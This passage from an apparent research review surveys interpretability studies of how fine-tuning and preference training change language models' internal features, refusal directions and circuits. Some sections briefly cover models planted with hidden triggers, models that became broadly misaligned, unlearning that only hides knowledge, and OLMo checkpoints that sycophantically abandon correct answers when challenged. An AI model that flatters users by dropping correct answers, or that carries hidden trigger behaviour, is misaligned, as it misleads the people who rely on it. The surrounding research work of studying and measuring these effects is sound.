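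A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because its features can be specific to one model, which can make a weak or relocated old feature look new. Results from either method are most convincing when they go against its bias, for instance when a dictionary trained on the base model leaves a large, structured error on the tuned model, or when a crosscoder places a behaviour among its shared features.

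Both are also affected by the instability of large dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features match between large SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds. A feature's absence from one dictionary may therefore be due only to the random seed.

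Crosscoders can miss changes too. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that limiting the number of active features favours common concepts that both models share. A rare change from fine-tuning contributes little to the total error, so the crosscoder may never learn a feature for it. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ between models. It also adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only the reserved features. Part of the training text consists of answers generated by each model, and both models process every answer.

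They tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a narrow behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word, and found features that controlled these behaviours when used for steering. The method is more sensitive, but the 80% was chosen before training and doesn't measure how much tuning changed the model. These narrow fine-tunes also involved no human feedback.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to each model and features they share. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, with 5% of the dictionary set aside as exclusive, the paper reports a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama that controls assertions of American exceptionalism. In its summary of the work, Anthropic also describes a feature exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B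 for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, and adds that the method doesn't determine where such features come from. These models also had different pretraining, so a feature found in only one may have nothing to do with tuning.

### Features after preference training

Galichin et al. and Minder et al. mostly compared base models with released assistants, so their results combine the effects of human feedback, SFT and the rest of post-training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to isolating preference training. It fits crosscoders to pairs of models from before and after training with DPO, KTO or ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT. None of these methods is reinforcement learning, so the study covers RLHF only in the loose sense.

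KTO, DPO and ORPO all kept most of the original features. KTO added new features, and a linear probe could then separate preferred from rejected answers better than before. Probes did worse after DPO and ORPO. DPO's new representations lay in subspaces perpendicular to the ones that had encoded preferences. ORPO left many shared features in place but weakened them.

The ORPO result looks like redistribution. The DPO result looks like a new direction, but the DPO features could also be old concepts that had little to do with preferences before training, since most directions would be nearly perpendicular to a small subspace by chance. Projecting the DPO features onto a wider set of base features would show which is true.

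*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fitted one crosscoder to a base model and its SFT version, and another to the base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. In both, most features had similar norms in the two models, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards the model-specific extremes. These tails differed markedly between SFT and reinforcement learning. Unlike the three groups found in 2024, this smooth decline has no natural boundary between strengthened and new features, so any count of "new" features depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

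### A fixed dictionary across training

Another way to avoid the opposite biases is to train one ordinary SAE on activations pooled from every stage of training. The dictionary can then include new directions, because its data includes later checkpoints. Since each feature has only one direction, no penalty can shrink one model's copy of it. A feature that training created would be inactive at the first checkpoint and active later.

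Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used this method on 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve maths problems. For each feature they measured drift, the change in its average activity from the first checkpoint to the last. Most of the change was in about ten features. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical typesetting and the start of a new step became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase occurred in the first 50 training steps.

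Adding the strengthened features to the starting model reproduced most of the improvement. It raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after the actual training. The share in the required format, correct or not, rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after training. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format, so early training mostly taught the model to put answers it could already find in the required format. A longer run of 2,000 steps did raise accuracy under this looser grading, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

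This is some of the best evidence for redistribution, because the method allowed for new features but the changes were concentrated in a few existing ones. It is weak evidence about human feedback, though, because the reward came from checking answers to maths problems. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so any direction that Qwen's earlier post-training had added would count as old. Like crosscoders, a pooled dictionary favours common features, so it might have no feature for a rare behaviour that appeared late in training.

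Venhoff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models reuse features of their base models by trying to reproduce their reasoning in the base models through steering. For each pair of models, they used a small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and optimised a steering vector in the base model for each type. The base model then wrote the answer, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply and when. This hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained by SFT on another model's reasoning.

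They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitating a teacher adds new ones. The hybrid gets a good deal of help, because the reasoning model chooses when to intervene. But both kinds of model get that help, so it can't easily explain the difference between 76% and 11%. Here too, the training for maths reasoning used no human preferences.

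### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

How much tuning seems to change a model can depend on whether we compare raw activations or features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools, then compared activations before and after training, both directly and through a frozen SAE. The cosine similarity between raw activations was at least 0.96 in every case, but between feature activities it fell as low as 0.557, for logical inference in layer 22. For refusal training in the same layer, it was 0.980 for raw activations and 0.707 for feature activities.

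Chopra takes the gap as a sign of substantial rewriting that the raw cosine doesn't show. That may be right, but the two figures also have very different baselines, and a raw cosine of 0.96 may not be high. For vectors of equal length, it means that the squared length of the change is 8% of the activation's. If an average common to all texts made up 90% of the squared length, the change would be almost as large as everything that distinguishes one text from another. This is plausible for Gemma 3 1B, because Jeong found that the base version's activations nearly all pointed the same way, though at a different layer.

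The feature cosine can exaggerate the change from fine-tuning. This SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its score falls below a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can switch a feature off. Measuring how far a random shift of the same size lowers the feature cosine would show how much of its drop to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning.

The study also doesn't compare a base model with an assistant. The model Chopra calls "base" is Google's instruction-tuned release, and the SAE comes from that release too. Gemma was therefore already an assistant before the later training, which was SFT without human feedback.

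### Comparing neuron by neuron

Comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning doesn't require a dictionary. Each transformer layer has a block of neurons between attention steps, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Neuron 2,760 of layer 28 is the same unit before and after fine-tuning, so a researcher can compare its vector and activity directly. This avoids false differences created by a dictionary's sparsity penalty and features missed because of its random seed.

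Researchers have mostly avoided studying models through individual neurons because a neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this matters less if one looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

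In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the model's earlier version. The models include some with hidden triggers, some that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some that picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They also examine models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and find that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

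The neuron comparison agrees with the SAE evidence for reuse and avoids the faults of learned dictionaries, but it is biased towards finding reuse. Fine-tuning can't add neurons, so every change appears in an old one. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons writing into 4,096 dimensions, enough that some combination of them can produce any direction. A new refusal direction could therefore arise from thousands of small changes to neurons that each keep roughly their old function. The comparison also leaves out attention heads, which write to the residual stream too. The fine-tuned models were experimental, with a planted behaviour or an unlearning objective, so comparing the neurons of a base model with those of its assistant version trained on human feedback would be a more direct test.

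## How tuning changes what a direction does to the output

A base model and its tuned version can share a direction, feature or neuron that affects the output in only one of them. In the approximation used earlier, adding a direction $v$ to the residual stream changes the log-odds of one reply over another by $g\cdot v$, where $g$ summarises the later layers, so tuning can change what $v$ does by changing $g$ alone. Some results suggest this happens. Sun and colleagues' feature for being addressed came from base models but promoted sycophantic answers only in the tuned versions. Tam's two policy features instead had much more effect on the base model's text.

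### A direction for explaining by analogy

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, argues most explicitly that tuning connects an existing direction to the output. The direction represents explaining by analogy, such as comparing the start of a network connection to knocking on a door. Xu took topics from question-and-answer forums and wrote prompts asking for either an analogy or a technical explanation. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, measured at the last prompt token. Xu then added it to the models' activations while they answered requests for technical explanations.

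Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy ($a$), its fluency ($f$) and whether it addressed the question ($q$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/f+1/q},$$

which stays low if any one of the three is low. Steering raised this score in all seven tuned models, by 0.15 to 0.81. In the tuned Gemma 2 9B it rose from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. Simply asking for an analogy worked better still, at 4.54.

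Xu repeated the search in the base versions, steering each model with its own direction at its best layer.

| Model pair | Steered base score | Steered tuned score | Highest cosine, any two layers | Cosine at the tuned model's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
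| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu sorts the models into three tiers. In the Gemma 2 base models, the direction is present but has no effect on the output. In the Qwen2.5 base models, which saw instruction data during pretraining, it is partly effective. In the tuned models, it is fully effective. The Llama 3.1 base model falls between Gemma and Qwen. On this account, pretraining builds the direction and tuning connects it to the output, with less left to connect in base models that have seen more instruction data.

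The account is plausible, but these measurements give it little support. "Present" means only that Xu could compute a difference in means, which is possible for any two sets of differently worded prompts. Even a network with random weights would produce a difference vector between prompts that contain the word "analogy" and prompts that don't.

The scores also mix the effect of steering with the general ability to answer. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for addressing the question in every condition, which would limit the harmonic mean to about 2.4 even if the analogies and prose were perfect. The tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 3.22 without steering, so most of its 2.54-point lead over the steered base model doesn't come from the direction. Xu acknowledges that the Gemma results can't fully distinguish an inert direction from a model that doesn't follow instructions, and relies on Qwen to make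 that distinction. But the steered Qwen2.5 14B base model scored 3.05, close to the 2.98 its tuned version scored without steering, so its score could also reflect a general ability to answer.

Xu's other measure, which doesn't require judging the text, is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. At the best layer it was 0.086 to 0.100 in the tuned Gemma models, and it never exceeded 0.018 in the base versions. This difference is weaker evidence that tuning changed the direction's effect than it appears, because the tuned Qwen2.5 32B also had a low value, 0.004. Xu takes the low value in base Gemma to mean that the direction isn't connected to the output, and the low value in Qwen to mean that it's already connected, so a low KL divergence can't distinguish the two cases. Xu also describes the Gemma base values as high in the paper's discussion,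 contrary to the reported results. Finally, Xu left each model's vector at its natural length, so a base model with a shorter vector would have been steered less strongly.

The cosines don't follow the tiers either. Llama has the lowest, although it is supposed to be the intermediate case. Qwen's values near 1 are the highest among all possible pairs of layers, of which the 32B model has over 4,000. When both directions come from the layer where steering worked best in the tuned model, the average cosine is slightly higher for Gemma than for Qwen.

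The study shows that these tuned models have a direction that promotes analogies. To test whether tuning changed the direction's effect, a researcher could add the tuned model's vector to both the base and tuned models while they continue an ordinary encyclopedia paragraph, which a base model can do well, and compare each model's output with its own unsteered output.

### False statements in the prompt

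A model's response to a false statement allows a cleaner comparison, because a base model can complete a sentence as easily as a tuned one. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model can repeat the false answer from the text or give the true one from memory. Both versions received identical tokens, with no chat template. A variant of the test replaced the single false sentence with a short passage that included invented supporting details.

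| Model | Follows one false sentence, base | Same, tuned | Follows false passage, base | Same, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to go along with a bare false sentence. If tuning had strengthened one general compliance signal, these figures should have risen, as agreement with users' opinions did in the OLMo model that Yang and colleagues tested. The comparison is indirect, since the models differ and the prompts here don't attribute the false sentence to a user. Still, the drop is evidence against the idea that tuning makes models defer to whatever they read.

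It is less clear whether the tuned models became more sceptical. The prompt repeats its opening words exactly, so the simplest continuation is to repeat the last word too. A model that had only become less prone to repetition would get the same scores. Pandere and colleagues think that coherent evidence explains why the longer passages overcame the tuned models' resistance, but those passages also state the false answer three to five times and end with a question. Repeating the bare sentence the same number of times would separate the effect of persuasion from that of repetition.

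#### The same heads after tuning

To see what tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output moved the model between the false answer in the text and the answer it remembered. "Context heads" favour the answer in the text, and "memory heads" favour the remembered one. They then measured the overlap between the lists of top heads in the base and tuned models, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight score $8/12\approx0.67$. The researchers decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean tuning had *gated* the circuit by changing how much the existing heads contribute, and that an overlap below 0.3 would mean it had *rewired* the circuit with different heads.

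The overlaps were 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Connections between components changed more. The overlaps among the top fifty connections were 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54, all above 0.3. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gated the circuit in all three families.

They also intervened on the heads. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages lowered the rate of following the false sentence by 31 percentage points in the base Llama, 41 in the base Qwen and 83 in the base Gemma. The drops in the tuned models were only 10, 12 and 34 points, but these models followed the sentence less often to begin with. As a fraction of each model's starting rate, the drops are similar:

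| Model | Fraction of context-following removed, base | Fraction removed, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 92% |

Random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. The top context heads therefore account for about as much of the behaviour after tuning as before it, which is good evidence that tuning preserved the mechanism.

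The study is less convincing about why the behaviour changed. Pandere and colleagues attribute it to a slight shift of the heads towards memory. They score each head from −1 (pure memory) to +1 (pure context), and the average shifts in the three families were −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046. One family moved slightly towards context, yet all three followed the false sentence at least 41 points less often. The score also measures only the balance between a head's two roles, so it would stay the same if the head's whole output halved. Comparing how much each head adds to the two answers before and after tuning would show whether the heads' signal is weaker or something else now outweighs it.

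### Swapping the late layers

The heads in the conflict study are mostly in the upper half of the network, but that is not necessarily where tuning changed it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) shows why the location of an effect can mislead. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and combined the early layers of one version with the late layers of the other, so the late layers processed the other version's residual stream at every token.

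For each prompt, Zhou let the base and tuned models write until their preferred next tokens first differed. Let $Y(\text{early},\text{late})$ be the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token at that point, for a given combination of early and late layers. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones then has two measurable effects, depending on which early layers come before them:

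$$\Delta_{\text{base}}=Y(\text{base},\text{tuned})-Y(\text{base},\text{base}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}}=Y(\text{tuned},\text{tuned})-Y(\text{tuned},\text{base}).$$

Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.759 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.439 when they followed the tuned model's. The difference, or interaction, averaged 1.680 logits and was positive in every pair. A researcher who examined only the tuned model might credit its late layers with all 2.439 logits, but less than a third of that effect appears without the tuned early layers.

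The linear approximation helps to explain the interaction. If $Y=g\cdot h$, with $h$ from the early layers and $g$ from the late ones, then

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}=(g_{\text{tuned}}-g_{\text{base}})\cdot(h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

The interaction is positive when tuning has made the late layers more responsive to what it changed in the early layers. If tuning had altered only the late layers, the interaction would be zero, and if it had altered only the early layers, swapping the late layers would have no effect. The results from the five pairs fit neither case.

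But a positive interaction can arise without a new direction. Suppose tuning doubles the activation along an old concept from 1 to 2, and also doubles the late layers' response to it from 1 to 2. The four combinations then give 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the tuned late layers add 1 after the base state and 2 after the tuned state, an interaction of 1. A new direction that only the tuned early layers write and only the tuned late layers read would give 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is also an interaction of 1. The tuned late layers still add 0.759 logits on the base state, so some of the late change works on signals the base model already had, but the rest could involve old directions, new ones or both.

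Late layers might malfunction when they receive another model's activations, so Zhou ran several checks. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's barely changed the interaction (1.609 logits before, 1.615 after). The interaction was also positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou made the split, from 40% of the depth to the last layer. Its size is probably not typical of ordinary text, since the first disagreement is a place where tuning matters most. At random later disagreements, it was 56% as large.

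#### When late changes stand alone

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's late layers depend on its tuned early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on maths problems. Its late layers raised the preferred maths token by 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after its own, so the increase didn't require OpenMath2's early layers. Over a broader set of prompts, the interaction between its early and late layers was −0.54, compared with 1.57 for Meta's Instruct version of the same base model and 2.20 for the final Tülu 3 model. Further pretraining on code or biomedical text produced almost no interaction on these prompts, so additional training isn't enough to cause it.

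These models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Zhou therefore fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed spelling. Prompts described the format in ordinary words in one condition and used a meaningless code such as "DAX" in the other. The target answers and the amount of training were identical, and the models learned the formats almost perfectly in both conditions.

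Using codes instead of ordinary wording raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama, and the increase appeared in all six pairs of training runs. Zhou suggests that a base model's early layers already distinguish a request for JSON from a request for plain text, so the late layers can learn to act on that distinction. The early layers make no such distinction for "DAX" until they are trained to. This explanation is reasonable, but it covers only the difference between codes and ordinary wording. With ordinary wording, all three Llama runs had strongly negative interactions, from −3.8 to −6.2, so the trained late layers worked better on the base model's state than on the trained model's own.

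The experiment matters for assistant training because harm and honesty are more like the familiar instructions than like the codes. A base model's early layers already represent them. Tuning could make the late layers use those representations while changing the earlier layers little. Comparing the base and tuned models' activations at a middle layer would then show almost no difference.

### Sharper clusters in a small subspace

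The early layers of the general assistants, however, evidently changed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives one description of how the residual stream changes across eight pairs of base and tuned models.

Guda gave the models 14 questions with one-word answers, each in 16 wordings. For every prompt, Guda removed the part of the activation that points towards the model's predicted token. The main directions along which the remaining activations differed form what Guda calls the discriminative subspace, part of a "prediction interface" near the output. Its effective size is the participation ratio,

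$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the centred energy along each main direction. Four directions with equal energy give a ratio of 4. With energies of (7, 1, 1, 1), as in the earlier example of redistribution, it is only 1.9.

The base models' ratios ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 and the tuned models' from 3.6 to 5.0, so tuning did not systematically widen this subspace. Within it, different wordings of the same question became more alike relative to other questions. The gap between same-question and different-question activation similarity, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), rose in all eight pairs, from 0.47–1.35 in the base models to 1.55–1.91 in the tuned ones.

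Guda concludes that tuning sharpens a structure that base models already have. The sharpening is well supported, at least for short questions with fixed answers. It is less certain that the structure is the same one before and after tuning, because Guda built the subspace separately in each model and compared the subspaces' sizes but not their directions. Two four-dimensional subspaces can be perpendicular to each other and still have the same participation ratio. Measuring the principal angles between the base and tuned subspaces would test whether tuning kept the same one.

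The link with prediction is also weaker than the name suggests. In the tuned models, the predicted token's direction was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation on these prompts, at about 84° on average. Removing it therefore changes little, and the discriminative subspace must be close to what an ordinary analysis of the largest variation would find. The result is best read as evidence that tuned models separate questions more cleanly along a few dominant directions. Later layers would then receive a more consistent signal, and the same response to that signal would affect the output more reliably.

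### Making a base model act as an assistant

If tuning mostly connects and strengthens what pretraining built, a small change might be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this on Qwen3-4B-Base. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds one learned vector to the residual stream at each of the 36 layers, using the same vectors for every token and prompt. It trains the vectors by gradient descent to improve the model's predictions of conversations from the Tülu 3 SFT data. The vectors contain about 92,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's 4 billion weights. A version with three vectors per layer gave the best results.

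With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions and described itself as an AI assistant. Its scores approached those of the tuned Qwen3-4B on 25 short tasks graded by Claude Haiku 4.5. It was worst at ending its turns. One of the better versions could usually hold a conversation for six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too.

Despite the title, this is a kind of post-training, because the vectors were trained on SFT examples with the usual SFT objective. Only the number of adjustable parameters was unusual. The experiment shows that a fixed shift, with no new weights to process the text, can bring out most of an assistant's basic behaviour. It is weaker evidence about base models in general, because Qwen's pretraining data is rich in conversation. The test was also small and didn't measure whether the model refused harmful requests.

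The experiment shows even less about what Qwen's own tuning did. The learned vectors had lengths of about 0.5 or less, while the activations of the base and tuned models differed by roughly 400 to 1,000 in most layers. The experimenter takes this to mean that the two methods work very differently. That may be true, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because later layers can amplify a small change made in an earlier one. A fairer test would measure how far the vectors moved the base model's final activations, and whether they moved them towards the tuned model's.

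#### Why a working vector may not be the one training used

Even a vector that reproduced the tuned model's behaviour exactly might not resemble anything that training added. In the linear approximation, a vector $v$ has the same effect after one adds to it any vector $n$ perpendicular to $g$:

$$g\cdot(v+n)=g\cdot v.$$

In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, $n$ can vary freely in 4,095 of them. If $n$ is perpendicular to $v$ and ten times as long, $v$ and $v + n$ are equally effective but have a cosine of only about 0.1. Each additional prompt or possible reply adds a condition the vector must meet, which narrows the choice. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of equivalent vectors remain, even if a researcher can read the model's activations at the relevant layer.

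Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether working steering vectors contain the concepts they promote. For 950 concepts in the tuned Gemma 2 2B, Shukla decomposed the vectors into sparse-autoencoder features and looked for the feature that matched each concept. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder's dictionary or its labels may partly explain this result, since large dictionaries are unstable and a concept can be spread over several features. But if vectors that steer towards a concept so rarely contain its feature, successful steering is poor evidence that training used the same direction.

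Removing a direction gives somewhat better evidence, as it did for refusal in the Gemma 2 9B base model, but there is no comparable evidence for the assistant vectors. A first test would be to subtract them from the tuned Qwen3-4B and check whether the model stops acting as an assistant.

### One direction with several functions

The effect of an assistant vector depended on how far it moved the activations, even though the direction stayed the same. One set worked best at 1.5 times its learned strength. At about three times the learned strength, vectors tended to make the model write in Spanish, and beyond about four times they made it stop immediately.

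The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model's concepts correspond to directions, that distance along a direction corresponds to the concept's intensity, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions to the second and third claims. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Each strength produced only its own task. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third.

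Neither result is possible if the later layers respond linearly, because doubling $v$ would then double $g\cdot v$ and change nothing else. Real layers contain neurons with thresholds. Suppose three neurons read the same direction, and their combined effect on some output is

$$f(x)=\max(0,x-1)-2\max(0,x-2)+\max(0,x-3),$$

where $x$ is the activation's position along that direction. The effect is zero up to $x=1$, rises to 1 at $x=2$, and returns to zero from $x=3$ onwards. Other neurons could promote a different output between 4 and 6. Similarly, a neuron with a threshold of 1.5 that reads the sum of two directions will ignore a push of 1 along either and respond to both together.

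One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, so they may be artefacts that never occur in normal use. Hewitt replies that difference-in-means vectors and dictionary features are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. This is only partly convincing, because a difference in means lies between activations that real texts produce, whereas an optimised vector can push a model's activations into regions they never otherwise reach. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that a direction can have several functions, but not how often the directions for truth or refusal do.

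That possibility still complicates the comparison of base and tuned models. Suppose both models have later layers that respond as $f$ does, and tuning only adds a constant offset of 1 along the direction, like the offsets Nakamura found across prompts. A push of 1 has no effect in the base model, because it moves the position from 0 to 1, where $f$ is still zero. The same push does have an effect in the tuned model, because it moves the position from 1 to 2, where $f$ is 1. A researcher would report that tuning had connected the direction to the output, although the later layers hadn't changed. To tell an offset from a changed response, the researcher would have to push both models over a range of strengths and plot the effect against the final position along the direction rather than the size of the push. If the two curves coincide, tuning has changed only the starting point.

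## Which training stage makes the change, and what the weights show

Most of the comparisons so far set a base model against a finished assistant, so "tuning" meant every stage of post-training at once. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo and Tülu 3 models. Both pipelines start with SFT, continue with DPO and end with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Researchers can repeat a measurement at each checkpoint to see at which stage it changed. They can also subtract one checkpoint's weights from the next's to get the exact change that a stage made to the weights.

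### Harmfulness directions across OLMo 3

Researchers have traced harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the final assistant. At each checkpoint they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at layer 15, separately for seven categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and hate speech.

The directions fall into three groups, with high cosine similarity within each group: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining (including the finished base model), and post-training. The largest single rotation occurs between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The directions then stay close to the SFT ones through DPO and reinforcement learning.

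All seven directions turned together. A constant offset can't explain this, because subtracting one average from another removes it. A shared refusal component is a better candidate. If SFT adds the same component to every category's contrast, the cosine between the least similar directions should rise most. For two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, adding the same perpendicular component of length 1 to both changes their cosine to $(c+1)/2$, so 0.2 rises to 0.6 while 0.8 rises only to 0.9. OLMo shows a similar pattern at SFT, where the two outliers, privacy and hate speech, moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction. But the measurement doesn't separate harm from refusal, so this explanation remains a guess.

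The researchers also added directions from six checkpoints to the final assistant, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the start of pretraining made its answers incoherent or, after rescaling, had no reliable effect. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly. Post-training directions were far more effective, and adding even a small amount of them caused many more refusals.

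Pretraining had therefore already produced a direction that the final model responds to, and SFT turned it into a much more effective one. The pretraining directions may have a weak effect because SFT added something new, or because the base model's contrast mostly captures topic. The same two explanations could account for the poor transfer of Llama 3.1's base refusal direction.

Directions from post-training separate harmful from harmless requests in pretraining checkpoints from about step 80,000, but this may not be evidence of an early origin. The test requests resembled those used to find the directions, and on such requests even the untrained network scored close to the maximum, because harmful and harmless requests use different words. The untrained network's score fell to near chance only on a set where the harmless requests were edited copies of the harmful ones.

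### SFT and preference training

SFT also makes the largest difference in other OLMo models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well OLMo 2 7B keeps track of information given earlier in the prompt. Recall failures fell from 194 out of 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 at the end of training. A probe's accuracy on the same information rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. In OLMo 2 1B, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found no working refusal direction in the base model, one after SFT, and a larger effect after DPO.

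These comparisons favour SFT, though, because it comes first and introduces the chat template, so any effect of learning the template counts as an effect of SFT. A fairer test starts both methods from the same base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. They trained the model to repeat itself more or less often, and to be more or less sycophantic, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen neurons that predicted it and found the main directions along which those neurons' activity varied. They then measured how much the subspace spanned by these directions overlapped with the base model's, using the average squared cosine of the principal angles.

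Overlap with the base model's subspace averaged 0.939 after DPO alone and 0.745 after SFT alone. Applying DPO after SFT did not move the subspace back towards the base model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while preference training mostly reweights what is already there.

Their own behaviour scores weaken that conclusion. SFT meant to increase sycophancy gave scores of 0.886 and 0.646 on two measures, and SFT meant to reduce it gave 0.442 and 0.330. The corresponding DPO scores were 0.370 and 0.474, and 0.342 and 0.436. DPO may have preserved the subspace because it hardly changed the behaviour. Comparing SFT and DPO runs that changed behaviour by the same amount would show whether the methods differ in how they affect the subspace.

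#### When DPO matters more

Preference training can have a large effect of its own. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint did so 32% of the time. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

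The cause was how the developers had made the preference pairs. For about half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. On this test the large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6%. The data contained no obvious examples of a model giving way. Only 11 conversations in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact, and those users were typically asking the model to update something it had missed.

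In Tülu 3 8B, by contrast, the same stage, DPO, slightly reduced sycophancy. A GPT judge had chosen the preference pairs for it from many models' answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on where the preferences come from, and the pairs they studied did not rely on human judges in either pipeline. The effect also depends on the test, as Yang and colleagues found much smaller effects on their sycophancy benchmarks.

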